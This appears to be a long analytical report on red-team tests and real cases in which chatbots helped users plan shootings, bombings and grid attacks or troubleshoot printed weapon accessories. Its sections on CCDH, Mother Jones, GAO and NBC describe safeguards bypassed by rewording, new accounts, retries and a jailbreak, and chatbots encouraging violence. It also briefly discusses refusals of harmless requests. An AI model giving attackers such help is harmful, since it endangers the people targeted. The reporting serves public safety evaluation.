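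The boys were Daniel, in the United States, and Liam, in Europe, according to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*. Nine scenarios were American and nine were Irish. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* lists school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings among them. Each scenario was a fixed script of four messages. Two showed that the boy was thinking about violence, and two asked for practical help with a target or a weapon. The testers ran every script twice on every chatbot and reported results only for the practical requests, which makes 72 replies per chatbot and 720 in all.

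According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, the testers judged each reply on whether it gave help that an attacker could act on and whether it discouraged him, so a reply could do both or neither. Discouraging him meant recognising the violent intent and warning about safety, morality or the law.

| Chatbot | Replies that gave practical help |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% |
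| Meta AI | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | More than 50% each |
| Snapchat's My AI | Less than 50% |
| Claude | At most 32% |

The figures for Perplexity and Meta AI come from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, and the one for ChatGPT comes from the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that Claude withheld help in 49 of its 72 replies, or 68%. The ten chatbots helped about 75% of the time on average, so the five in the middle row must have averaged more than 80%.

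Discouragement was much rarer, appearing in 12% of all replies, or about 86 of 720. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies, or about 55, which leaves roughly 31 of 648 for the other nine chatbots. Claude discouraged more often than it refused, so at least six of its replies must have discouraged the boy without clearly refusing him.

These percentages are less exact than they look. If ChatGPT's 72 replies were independent, its 61% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. But the replies came from only 18 scenarios, with two requests in each and two runs of each script, and replies within a scenario probably tend to be similar. In the worst case, there are only 18 independent observations and the margin is about 23 points. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is still clear with that margin, but a ten-point gap between two chatbots in the middle of the list would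 mean very little.

### Reading the questions together

Many of the practical requests were alarming only because of the rest of the conversation. People ask where a building is or which shops sell something for all sorts of reasons, and a chatbot that refused every such question would be much less useful.

A chatbot that ignores the rest of the conversation has to treat everyone who sends the same request alike. Perplexity in effect answered everybody. My AI seems to have refused everybody on some subjects. The Irish Examiner quotes it telling a user that it could not provide information about buying guns, and the reply did not mention anything he had said before. Such a rule denies that information to a boy planning a shooting, but also to a hunter.

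Claude got the best results, at least partly because it connected each message to the earlier ones. In one Irish scenario, the user asked an ordinary shopping question. Claude refused to answer, citing the "clear pattern" of his questions, listed the earlier ones, and offered crisis services. It could presumably have answered the same question in a conversation about cooking.

The chatbots that failed had the same information. These models can read whole books at a time, so forgetting is very unlikely to explain their failure on a four-message script. Copilot said it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice about rifles. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a milder form of the same weakness in Anthropic's self-harm tests.

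The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Gizmodo calls Snapchat's My AI a wrapper around ChatGPT. If that is right, the two chatbots share the same technology, yet My AI refused most of the time while ChatGPT helped 61% of the time, perhaps just because Snapchat added instructions and filters. Character.AI had a filter too, but in at least one case the removal notice appeared only after the user could read the harmful part. The testers counted seven cases in which Character.AI actively encouraged violence, and in six it also helped with the planning.

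CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argued that the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". He is probably right about these scripts, because the boys all but stated their intentions. That also made the test easy. Someone trying to draw out the information gradually would leave out the warning signs, so a chatbot that did well in the Daniel and Liam tests might still give that person everything he asked for.

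The scoring also rewarded refusals without penalizing unnecessary ones. All 720 replies came from conversations with a violent user, so a chatbot that refused every message from anybody would have had a perfect score. Running the same practical requests after harmless openings would have shown whether Claude was responding to the pattern of the conversation or was just quicker to refuse. The one reply quoted above suggests that it was responding to the pattern, at least some of the time.

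### What the companies said and changed

OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading". One fair criticism is that a reply could count as help even if a search engine would have found the same information. For instance, ChatGPT supplied a campus map, which schools often publish. But a boy does not tell a search engine whom he hates just before asking for the map, and a person who had heard this would not give it to him.

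Most of the companies said they had already improved their products. OpenAI said it had updated its model to detect violent content better and refuse it more often. Google said the testers had used an older model that no longer ran Gemini, and that the model had still answered some of the messages appropriately. Microsoft also reported fixes, and Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers on its service. Meta said it had taken "immediate steps to fix the issue identified" and had contacted police forces around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks.

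Newer models are not always safer. CCDH had earlier asked ChatGPT about self-harm, alcohol and similar subjects through accounts for 13-year-olds, and found harmful content in 43% of replies. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was safer when it came out in August 2025, but when CCDH asked it the same questions, the figure was 53%. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) reports these results in its record of a May 2026 CCDH briefing, where CCDH said it would also test the next generation of ChatGPT. According to NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings*, CCDH's researchers were not sure that Claude would do as well a second time, because Anthropic had since dropped a long-standing safety pledge.

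Testers have kept finding problems with products meant for young people. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, found that the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as OpenAI had described. OpenAI tightened its limits on weapons information for teenagers in the same month, October 2026.

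### One reporter and two accounts

A reporter for the American magazine Mother Jones, who has investigated mass shootings for fourteen years, ran a much smaller test on 14 April 2026 and published it in May. He opened a free ChatGPT account and, in voice mode, acted like someone preparing an attack. After he showed signs of intent, ChatGPT switched to reminders about safety and the law, and it responded in much the same way each time he tried again.

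He then opened another account, which took about a minute. ChatGPT again began by answering harmless questions, but this time it kept helping as his messages pointed more and more plainly to a mass shooting. Over about twenty minutes it gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics, along with a good deal of encouragement. He never said outright that he meant to kill anyone, because real attackers often hide their intent. Late in the conversation, ChatGPT began refusing again. He got past the refusals once by telling it his real occupation, which it could not verify, but after that it kept refusing.

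Two conversations are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT fails, because one failure in two tries is statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. But the test shows that the failure was possible on an ordinary free account in April 2026, months after OpenAI had said publicly that its safeguards were improving.

The reporter had also found the easiest way to retry, which was to use a new account. If only one new account in ten would have helped him, and accounts behaved independently, trying ten would have given him a 65% chance of finding one that helped, and would have taken an afternoon. Whatever made ChatGPT cautious on his first account evidently did not carry over to the second. OpenAI's safety summaries, which pass warning signs from one chat to the next, would presumably not have carried over either, unless OpenAI had worked out that both accounts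 were his.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say why the two conversations went differently. It may have been chance, with one early helpful answer leading to the next, or the slightly different wording may have mattered. A lasting refusal, recorded outside the model, would have stopped him from reopening a subject that ChatGPT had just declined to discuss, but it would not have undone the advice he already had.

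The magazine showed the full exchange to an expert in threat assessment (identifying and preventing planned attacks), who spoke anonymously. He thought the approach valid and the results "very disturbing". He objected mainly to the tone. Young attackers are often unsure about killing people and about dying themselves, and he said that someone in that state needs to be asked what is wrong and told plainly that the plan is a bad idea. A stock sentence about responsible practices, surrounded by tactical advice, does not meet that need. By that standard, CCDH was right to score discouragement separately from refusal.

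OpenAI declined to answer the magazine's questions about the test, including whether its automated systems had flagged the account. It said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. The magazine disclosed that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. That is a reason to read the magazine's commentary with some care, but the commentary is separate from the transcript, which the magazine printed at length.

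### A government test with more time

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gave its investigators much longer. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, they covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, and GAO released the results on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people, and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid.

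All four chatbots resisted at some point, but all supplied usable information within twelve hours of testing. GAO kept its prompts and methods secret and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. It went further than CCDH or Mother Jones in checking the help it received. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that outside experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", although one proposed a date when the event was not taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

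Twelve hours of arguing with a chatbot is a short time to spend planning an attack. If companies measure safeguards by the effort needed to get past them, as the safety case described earlier proposes, this result is poor for all four. However, the investigators were professionals who drew on their own experience and outside sources to assemble the plans. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators did. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an internet search. GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring the speed advantage was outside its scope.

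GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing companies. The investigators succeeded four times out of four, but with only an even chance each time, they would still have had a one in sixteen chance of doing so. The results are better evidence that a skilled and patient tester could get past each of these products in spring 2026 than that such a tester usually would.

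One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether these deletions were safety measures or errors. A late suspension can still prevent further conversations, but a user who already has the help he wanted may not need them.

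OpenAI replied that GAO had tested an older ChatGPT and that the company had made considerable improvements since, including in its GPT-6 models, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). As evidence, OpenAI sent GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the replies that GAO had obtained, and the model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives.

The replay is better evidence than an assurance alone, but it favors the newer model because GAO's investigators had adjusted their requests in response to what the older ChatGPT did. With Astra, they would have seen different refusals and tried different things. A fairer test would give the investigators another twelve hours with Astra.

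### Whether length was to blame

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Ma, Liu and colleagues later measured the same weakness in small models.

The outside tests do little to confirm OpenAI's claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations. CCDH's scripts were four messages long, so the chatbots that failed did so in short exchanges, where OpenAI considers its safeguards strongest. In the Mother Jones test, the refusals returned towards the end of the conversation, the reverse of what OpenAI described. The chatbots GAO tested refused at first and helped later, but an investigator who spends hours on a chatbot also learns what works, and that would produce the same sequence even if the safeguards never weakened.

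To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to send an identically worded request many times, both at the start of new chats and at the end of long ones. None of these testers did that. Given the laboratory results and OpenAI's own statement, long conversations probably do cause failures. But on this evidence chatbots can also fail in short ones, since several of the most popular would help a boy who had made his violent mood obvious a minute earlier.

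### Tests on making weapons

Nearly all of these tests concern choosing weapons, finding targets and planning attacks. Requests for help making a weapon should be easier to refuse, since companies' rules single out step-by-step instructions. The few tests of such requests gave very uneven results.

In October 2025, NBC News used a known jailbreak to ask OpenAI models for instructions for explosives and biological agents, among other things. According to Mediafax, the smaller models o4-mini and GPT-5 mini gave dangerous answers in almost half the tests, and the open-weight models oss-20b and oss-120b did so in 97% of theirs. GPT-5, then the main model in ChatGPT, refused in all twenty tests. Claude, Gemini and Grok also refused.

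Twenty refusals in a row are encouraging, but a model that failed 14% of the time would still refuse twenty times in a row about 5% of the time. The difference between models from the same company is more worrying. Both smaller models were available in ChatGPT, so a user's protection depended on which model answered.

The test closest to gun-making comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. In December 2025 it published tests of open-source models, in which a request about ghost guns and silencers produced harmful content 68% of the time. According to Jewish Insider (2025), the prompt also asked how people barred from owning a gun could buy one, so the 68% covers buying guns as well as making them.

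Jewish News' *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) criticised the study because its prompts, sent to 17 models, were long and contrived. This criticism is weaker for weapons than for the insults the article discusses, because someone who wants an untraceable gun might be willing to write an elaborate story to get a chatbot's help, which nobody needs to do to get antisemitic jokes from one.

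The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published an account of a more systematic comparison, a benchmark by the group Tech Against Terrorism. It compares closed and open-weight models on how willing they are to help terrorists and how much practical uplift they give. The first results were poor. It makes sense to measure willingness and uplift separately, because a model that agrees to everything but gets the details wrong is a different problem from a capable one that occasionally gives in.

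None of these testers held a long conversation with a commercial chatbot about making a gun at home. The ADL figure comes from models running without a company's monitoring, and the CCDH figures come from short scripts about other kinds of help, so neither is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT or Claude would eventually help a patient user with a 3D printer make a gun. A tester could measure this without publishing anything dangerous by having a gunsmith score the replies privately and releasing only the rates, much as GAO withheld its prompts. The gunsmith could also ask legitimate questions of their own and record how many the chatbot refused.

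## Case records of real attacks, and how much chatbot help added

Testers who pose as attackers stop before anyone gets hurt, so they can't show how much a chatbot adds to a real attack. Police, court and company records can partly show this, though much of what is public comes from lawsuits and from criminal charges not yet tested in court. In the two shootings with the fullest records, the guns seem to have come from the attackers' families, so those cases offer little evidence that chatbots help people get guns. There is much stronger evidence that a company can spot a dangerous user and then lose track of her.

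### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old woman shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself.

OpenAI's automated system had already flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and staff had reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They shut the account down but did not tell the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, put it in a letter to the Canadian government sixteen days after the shooting. According to Canadian court filings described in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026), some employees were alarmed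 enough to recommend alerting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

Up to the ban, the safeguards had detected what they were meant to detect. But she soon started using a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return failed to detect her. The company found the second account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes some of what she did after the ban. The magazine reviewed material from her chat history and spoke to people who knew about it. In September 2025 she showed ChatGPT an ammunition device she had 3D-printed, and it praised her work. Some weeks later she described a fault in the device, and ChatGPT explained the likely cause and offered to help her fix it. In December she asked for advice on printing another accessory.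 ChatGPT refused, citing safety, but gave her the advice when she made the same request again.

The headline slightly overstates this, since the advice in the article was about accessories, not a gun. Mother Jones also reports repeated conversations about building and using firearms but doesn't quote most of them, so the full history may be worse.

The December exchange was a simple failure. The model answered the same request inconsistently, so she only had to try again, without a long build-up or an elaborate story. A lasting refusal would probably have held, at least within that conversation. The troubleshooting was closer to gradual elicitation. It came in pieces over several weeks, so a monitor that read one conversation at a time might have missed the connection. The published excerpts don't show how she divided her chats, so nobody outside OpenAI can check.

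It is harder to say how much the advice added to the attack. Global News' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) describes an FBI complaint alleging that the shooter stole guns and ammunition from her family's gun safe, and that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had once confiscated and returned one of the guns she meant to use. She may also have used some printed accessories in the attack, a claim the FBI attributes to her alleged accomplice, James Bryant of Washington State.

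Bryant's alleged role makes it even harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Investigators say that the two talked online every day, and that Bryant gave her advice and money during the six months before the shooting. A grand jury indicted Bryant in October 2026 for conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). Bryant has pleaded not guilty and is in jail awaiting trial. The court documents don't mention ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, she had guns at home, an adult encouraging her and money to spend, in addition to the chatbot's advice. That advice may have made the accessories work better, which may have made the attack deadlier, but the public record doesn't yet settle either point.

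### When to tell the police

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria for telling the police about users more flexible, because a person planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's minister for artificial intelligence wanted the new standard to cover old cases too, and asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year.

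OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement seem to have risen sharply. It used to make about 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in that quarter alone and notes that the company gave no baseline. If the older figure is right, the yearly rate has grown at least 27-fold, though some of that may come from having more users. The count also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, which matters most.

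Two other cases in the Journal's investigation show why staff found these decisions hard. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had acted out a school shooting in detail with ChatGPT for hours at a time. As far as OpenAI's employees know, the boy in Texas hasn't hurt anyone. If he had, his case would now look as obvious as the one in British Columbia.

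One can set the decision out roughly as an inequality. Let q be the chance that a user would carry out an attack, e the chance that a report to the police would prevent it, H the harm of the attack, and c the harm that a police visit does to somebody who was never going to attack anyone. Reporting the user does more good than harm when

q × e × H > (1 − q) × c

Suppose q is 1% and e is 30%. Then reporting the user is justified if H is more than 330 times c. A school shooting is surely more than 330 times as bad as an unwarranted police visit, even a frightening one, so on these invented numbers OpenAI should report the user whether or not an attack looks imminent. This seems to me a strong argument against the old threshold.

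The problem is that the inequality also supports reporting users who have only a one in 10,000 chance of attacking. Reporting them would require H to be about 33,000 times c, and many people would still accept that ratio for a massacre.

The argument stops there because e would fall. Police who received thousands of reports would have to skim them, and users who expected the company to report them would stop confiding in the chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that OpenAI cited distress to young people and their families as one reason for caution. It also quotes Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, who warned against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

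The value of e is uncertain even in the British Columbia case. The police already knew about her mental health problems and had already removed guns from the house once. A report in June 2025 might have persuaded them to do more, or they might only have added it to the file they already had.

Lawsuits have focused on OpenAI not alerting the authorities. Victims' families sued in April 2026, claiming that this was negligent (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Survivors filed 30 more suits in September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia's government has also sued. The province has since changed governments, and the departing attorney general called on the incoming premier to confirm that the case would continue (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*). WSOC-TV reported that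 American prosecutors also mentioned the shooting in the letters they sent to AI companies in December 2026.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Investigators say that the suspect, who faces multiple charges, asked ChatGPT for advice on weapons and on the attack itself. Jacobs (2026) reports that he used a service weapon belonging to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, so the case did not involve a 3D-printed or homemade gun.

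Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026 and widened it into a criminal investigation two weeks later. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit alleges negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* (2026) reported that the state also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters and wants to hold Altman personally liable. In September, Uthmeier filed again in the same case, seeking to stop OpenAI's development work, according to The News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

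OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", and that it had not encouraged anything illegal. It also said that after the shooting it identified an account linked to the suspect and passed the information to the police. Bond points out that nobody outside the company knows whether its systems had flagged the account before the shooting.

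The reply is fairly good as an argument about information. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes the same case more bluntly, arguing that the suspect could have found everything with a basic search and that a motivated criminal won't give up because a chatbot refuses to help. The suspect had a deputy's gun within reach, so he probably didn't lack facts about guns.

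But Uthmeier also complains that ChatGPT keeps helping people who are pursuing violence. The fact that each answer was publicly available doesn't answer that complaint, just as it didn't excuse the campus map in CCDH's test. A court may have to decide from the logs whether this suspect's messages made his intentions clear enough to notice.

### Has a chatbot helped anyone make a gun?

There is no known police or court record of a chatbot helping someone make a complete gun that they then used in a crime. The closest is the British Columbia case, which involved printed accessories.

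Other attackers have used chatbots in cases that did not involve making a gun. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at his school in May 2025.

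People who did make guns seem to have managed with older sources. British officers arrested David Boylett in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, when he was about fifteen minutes' work away from finishing a printed gun. He had many documents and instructional videos. He pleaded guilty in January 2026 and received a sentence of four and a half years in August, according to the National Crime Agency's *Gun obsessive jailed for printing 3D firearm* (2026). Chatbots were available by July 2024, when police searched Robert Adamski's London flat. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for printing 3D gun parts at London flat* (2025) mentions a digital manual, online searches and a Telegram group, but no chatbot. Adamski received a 15-year sentence for firearms and terrorism offences.

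These records can't rule out that chatbots are already helping people make weapons. Possessing an illegal gun is enough for a conviction, so prosecutors have little reason to look for a chat log or to mention one in a press release. Someone who runs a model on their own computer also leaves no record with any company.

In October 2026 the American activist Cody Wilson, whose company posted the first printable gun in 2013, unveiled a pistol that he said an AI had designed. He had built his own model and trained it on a large library of gun files. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm* notes that Google's Gemini refuses to discuss making such guns at all. The pistol reportedly fires, but experts criticised its design, parts of which the model seemed to have hallucinated. The article mentions no charges against Wilson. His demonstration is evidence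 that a specialised model can produce a gun design, but because he has been making guns for over a decade, it is poor evidence about what a beginner could make with an ordinary chatbot.

### If the files are public anyway

Designs for printed guns have circulated since 2013, so a sceptic may reasonably ask what a chatbot's refusal achieves. The best support for this doubt comes from Everytown (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. It collected figures from twenty US cities and found that police recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by about 1,000%, from a few dozen in 2020 to hundreds in 2024.

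A rise of 1,000% means eleven times as many recoveries. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nobody could use it for more than half of that period. If growth was steady, recoveries rose by about 82% a year and had already more than tripled by 2022. But Everytown published only the overall change, so it's unclear from its figures whether growth sped up once chatbots became common.

The figures count only guns that the police found and recognised as printed, so some of the rise may come from officers getting better at recognising them. The federal regulation of ghost gun kits in 2022 may also have pushed some people towards printers, as Everytown's account suggests. Whatever the causes, the trade grew this fast without chatbots, so it doesn't depend on them.

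The files may also become less openly available, though this won't remove the copies people already have. *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports that Washington State has passed a law covering the files as well as the guns, California has sued websites that host the files, and a federal appeals court has found that regulating their distribution may not violate the Constitution.

The reply to the sceptic is that a chatbot, unlike a file, can explain a step the reader doesn't follow, work out why something has failed, and adapt its advice to the reader's tools. The British Columbia case gives this reply some support. The shooter had already printed the device when ChatGPT diagnosed the fault, so whatever design she used had not been enough on its own.

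### Measuring what a chatbot adds

How much uplift a chatbot gives depends on how skilled the user already is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has four steps that must all succeed. Someone with some skill, who succeeds at each step 70% of the time, finishes the project 24% of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). If a chatbot raises the success rate at each step to 90%, that person finishes 66% of the time, an uplift of 42 percentage points.

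The chatbot helps people of intermediate skill most. An expert whose chance of success on each step rises from 95% to 97% gains only about 7 percentage points in the chance of completing every step. A complete beginner who goes from 20% to 40% on each step gains about 2, because he still nearly always fails at least one.

This weakens the sceptic's argument, because although public files can substitute for a chatbot, they can also lift a beginner into the middle range, where a chatbot's explanations make the most difference. If files alone raised our beginner's chance of success on each step from 20% to 70%, the chatbot's uplift would grow from 2 points to as much as 42. But enthusiasts on forums and in chat groups can also answer questions, and a chatbot may add little for someone who has a patient human expert to ask.

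An experiment could replace these invented numbers with real ones. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to three groups, one with the ordinary internet, one with a commercial chatbot and its safeguards, and one with the same chatbot without them. The difference in success rates between the last two groups would measure the effect of the refusals. Researchers shouldn't ask volunteers to make untraceable guns, so the task would have to be a harmless mechanical project of similar difficulty, and they would have to train the safeguarded chatbot to refuse help with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 24% to 40%, they would need about 130 people in each group.

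Much of the research on uplift so far concerns biology, and its results would apply only loosely to guns. Laboratory work can fail for reasons a beginner can't see, and explanation can't replace practice. With guns, a 3D printer does part of the handiwork, and a person can often see a mechanical fault and describe it to a chatbot. A small uplift in a biology laboratory therefore wouldn't prove that the uplift for guns is small. A large one wouldn't prove much either, because so much help with guns is already available elsewhere.

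Even a well-run experiment in which volunteers make a harmless object would leave out much of what happens in real attacks. Volunteers take part for a few afternoons, while the shooter in British Columbia talked to ChatGPT about guns for eight months. Volunteers also have no violent intentions for a chatbot to encourage. Violence prevention experts told Mother Jones that chatbots gather tactical information far more efficiently than ordinary searches do, and that their human-like manner can encourage a troubled person's plans. Such an experiment could test something like the first claim but not the second.

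### Models that never refuse

Refusals by ChatGPT or Claude matter less if a user can get the same help from a model that never refuses. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, lists more than 6,000 open-weight models whose refusals people have removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing refusals used to take an expert, but free software can now do it in minutes, and the modified models can run on a cheap laptop.

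Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best commercial ones, according to the International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites. If so, the best open-weight models are now about as capable as the version of ChatGPT that the shooter in British Columbia was using in late 2025, though they need far better hardware than a cheap laptop. In the uplift calculation, open-weight models raise the chance that an attack succeeds without the hosted chatbot, so the chatbot's refusal can prevent less.

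Her case also suggests that convenience matters a lot. After OpenAI banned her, she returned to ChatGPT with a new account, and nothing published so far suggests that she looked for a model without refusals. One case is weak evidence, but many people who drift towards violence probably have little interest in installing software, and for them the product they already use matters most.

A company that hosts a chatbot has a chance to notice a dangerous user, which nobody has when the model runs on a private computer. A user whom the chatbot keeps refusing may switch to a private model. That risk doesn't justify helping him, but it does make it more important to review the accounts of people who keep asking, rather than relying on refusals alone to stop them.

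Developers could make open-weight models safer before release by filtering their training data. Early research suggests that removing material about biological weapons makes a model less likely to give harmful answers on the subject. Material about guns would be harder to filter because guns appear in so much writing about history, law and sport, and in fiction. Open-weight models without refusals also have legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of possible attacks.

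### Blocking the printer

If the files and models remain available, the printer is another place to intervene. New York has passed a law requiring 3D printers sold in the state to include technology that blocks the printing of guns and gun parts, and California followed in September 2026 with the law described earlier. Twenty prosecutors have asked three large manufacturers, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to adopt New York's standard for every printer they sell in the United States, according to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies*.

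The great advantage of a printer-level block over a chatbot's refusal is that it works the same way whether the instructions come from a 2013 file, a stranger on a forum or a model without refusals.

*US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026), an article in the trade publication Fabbaloo, calls the request "literally impossible to implement" because gun parts look too much like harmless ones. It adds that desktop printers make only some of a gun's parts. "Impossible" is too strong if the goal is to catch some gun parts, since Everytown describes software already on the market that detects common ones. But manufacturers also have to consider how many harmless parts the software would block. If one print job in 100,000 were a gun part, and the software caught all of those but wrongly blocked one harmless job in 1,000, it would block about a hundred harmless jobs for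 every gun part.

Manufacturers can also block files before they reach a printer. After a letter from the Manhattan district attorney, Creality took steps to keep gun files off its online storage service, where a mistaken block inconveniences the user less than a printer that won't print. But people can still load files from a memory card, and New York's law covers printers sold in the state, so it doesn't affect those people already own.

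## Company rules, prosecutors' demands and complaints from gun owners

State laws can specify what a printer must block, but companies mostly decide what their chatbots will explain about weapons. Their public rules are short and often prohibit much more than the chatbots actually refuse. Prosecutors find the rules too vague to protect anyone. Gun owners can't rely on them either, because a chatbot may help with a lawful task one month and refuse it the next.

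### What the companies forbid

Companies write two kinds of rules. Usage policies apply to customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. Model guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, describe how the model should reply. The two can differ, so a customer can break the usage policy with a request that the model answers.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". The clause does not mention guns, the user's intent or the law. Taken literally, it would stop a hunter from asking why his rifle jams. OpenAI evidently does not mean that, since ChatGPT has given at least one gun owner detailed shopping advice. The wording is the same as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), although ChatGPT's behaviour seems to have changed.

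Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using Claude to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons, even where doing so is legal. It forbids buying or selling them only when that is illegal. A licensed dealer may therefore use Claude to help sell rifles, but on a literal reading a licensed gunsmith may not use it to help alter them.

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The earlier wording, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, covered weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". A gunsmith who worked only on deer rifles could have argued, though weakly, that this didn't apply to him. The new wording refers to "lethal or destructive force", which makes that argument harder. Anthropic relaxes some rules for selected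 government customers, but its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) kept the ban on designing or using weapons even for them.

Under Google's guidelines for the Gemini app, the chatbot should avoid producing "guides for building weapons" and other material that would enable dangerous activities. Google's separate policy for users, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), bars content that facilitates illegal activities, so whether it covers a request for help making a weapon depends partly on where the user lives. Google allows some exceptions, according to Search Engine Journal.

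Only Meta names guns in its rules. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* lists "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)" among the activities that risk death or injury. Meta used the same words for Llama 3. Read strictly, they prohibit the whole subject of guns, including a museum's catalogue of muskets. But Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta has little chance of finding out who breaks the rule.

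Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, has separate guidelines of more than 200 pages. The public knows about them because Reuters obtained the internal document, as Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reported. Meta AI gave practical help in 97% of CCDH's tests, but outsiders could not check whether this broke Meta's rules.

| Company | Public rule on making weapons | Names guns | Depends on intent | Depends on the law |
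|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No weapons development, procurement or use | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | No developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons | No | No | Only for buying, selling and transferring |
| Google | Gemini should not produce guides for building weapons | No | No | In a separate policy for users |
| Meta (Llama models) | No use related to guns and illegal weapons, including weapon development | Yes | No | Not for guns |

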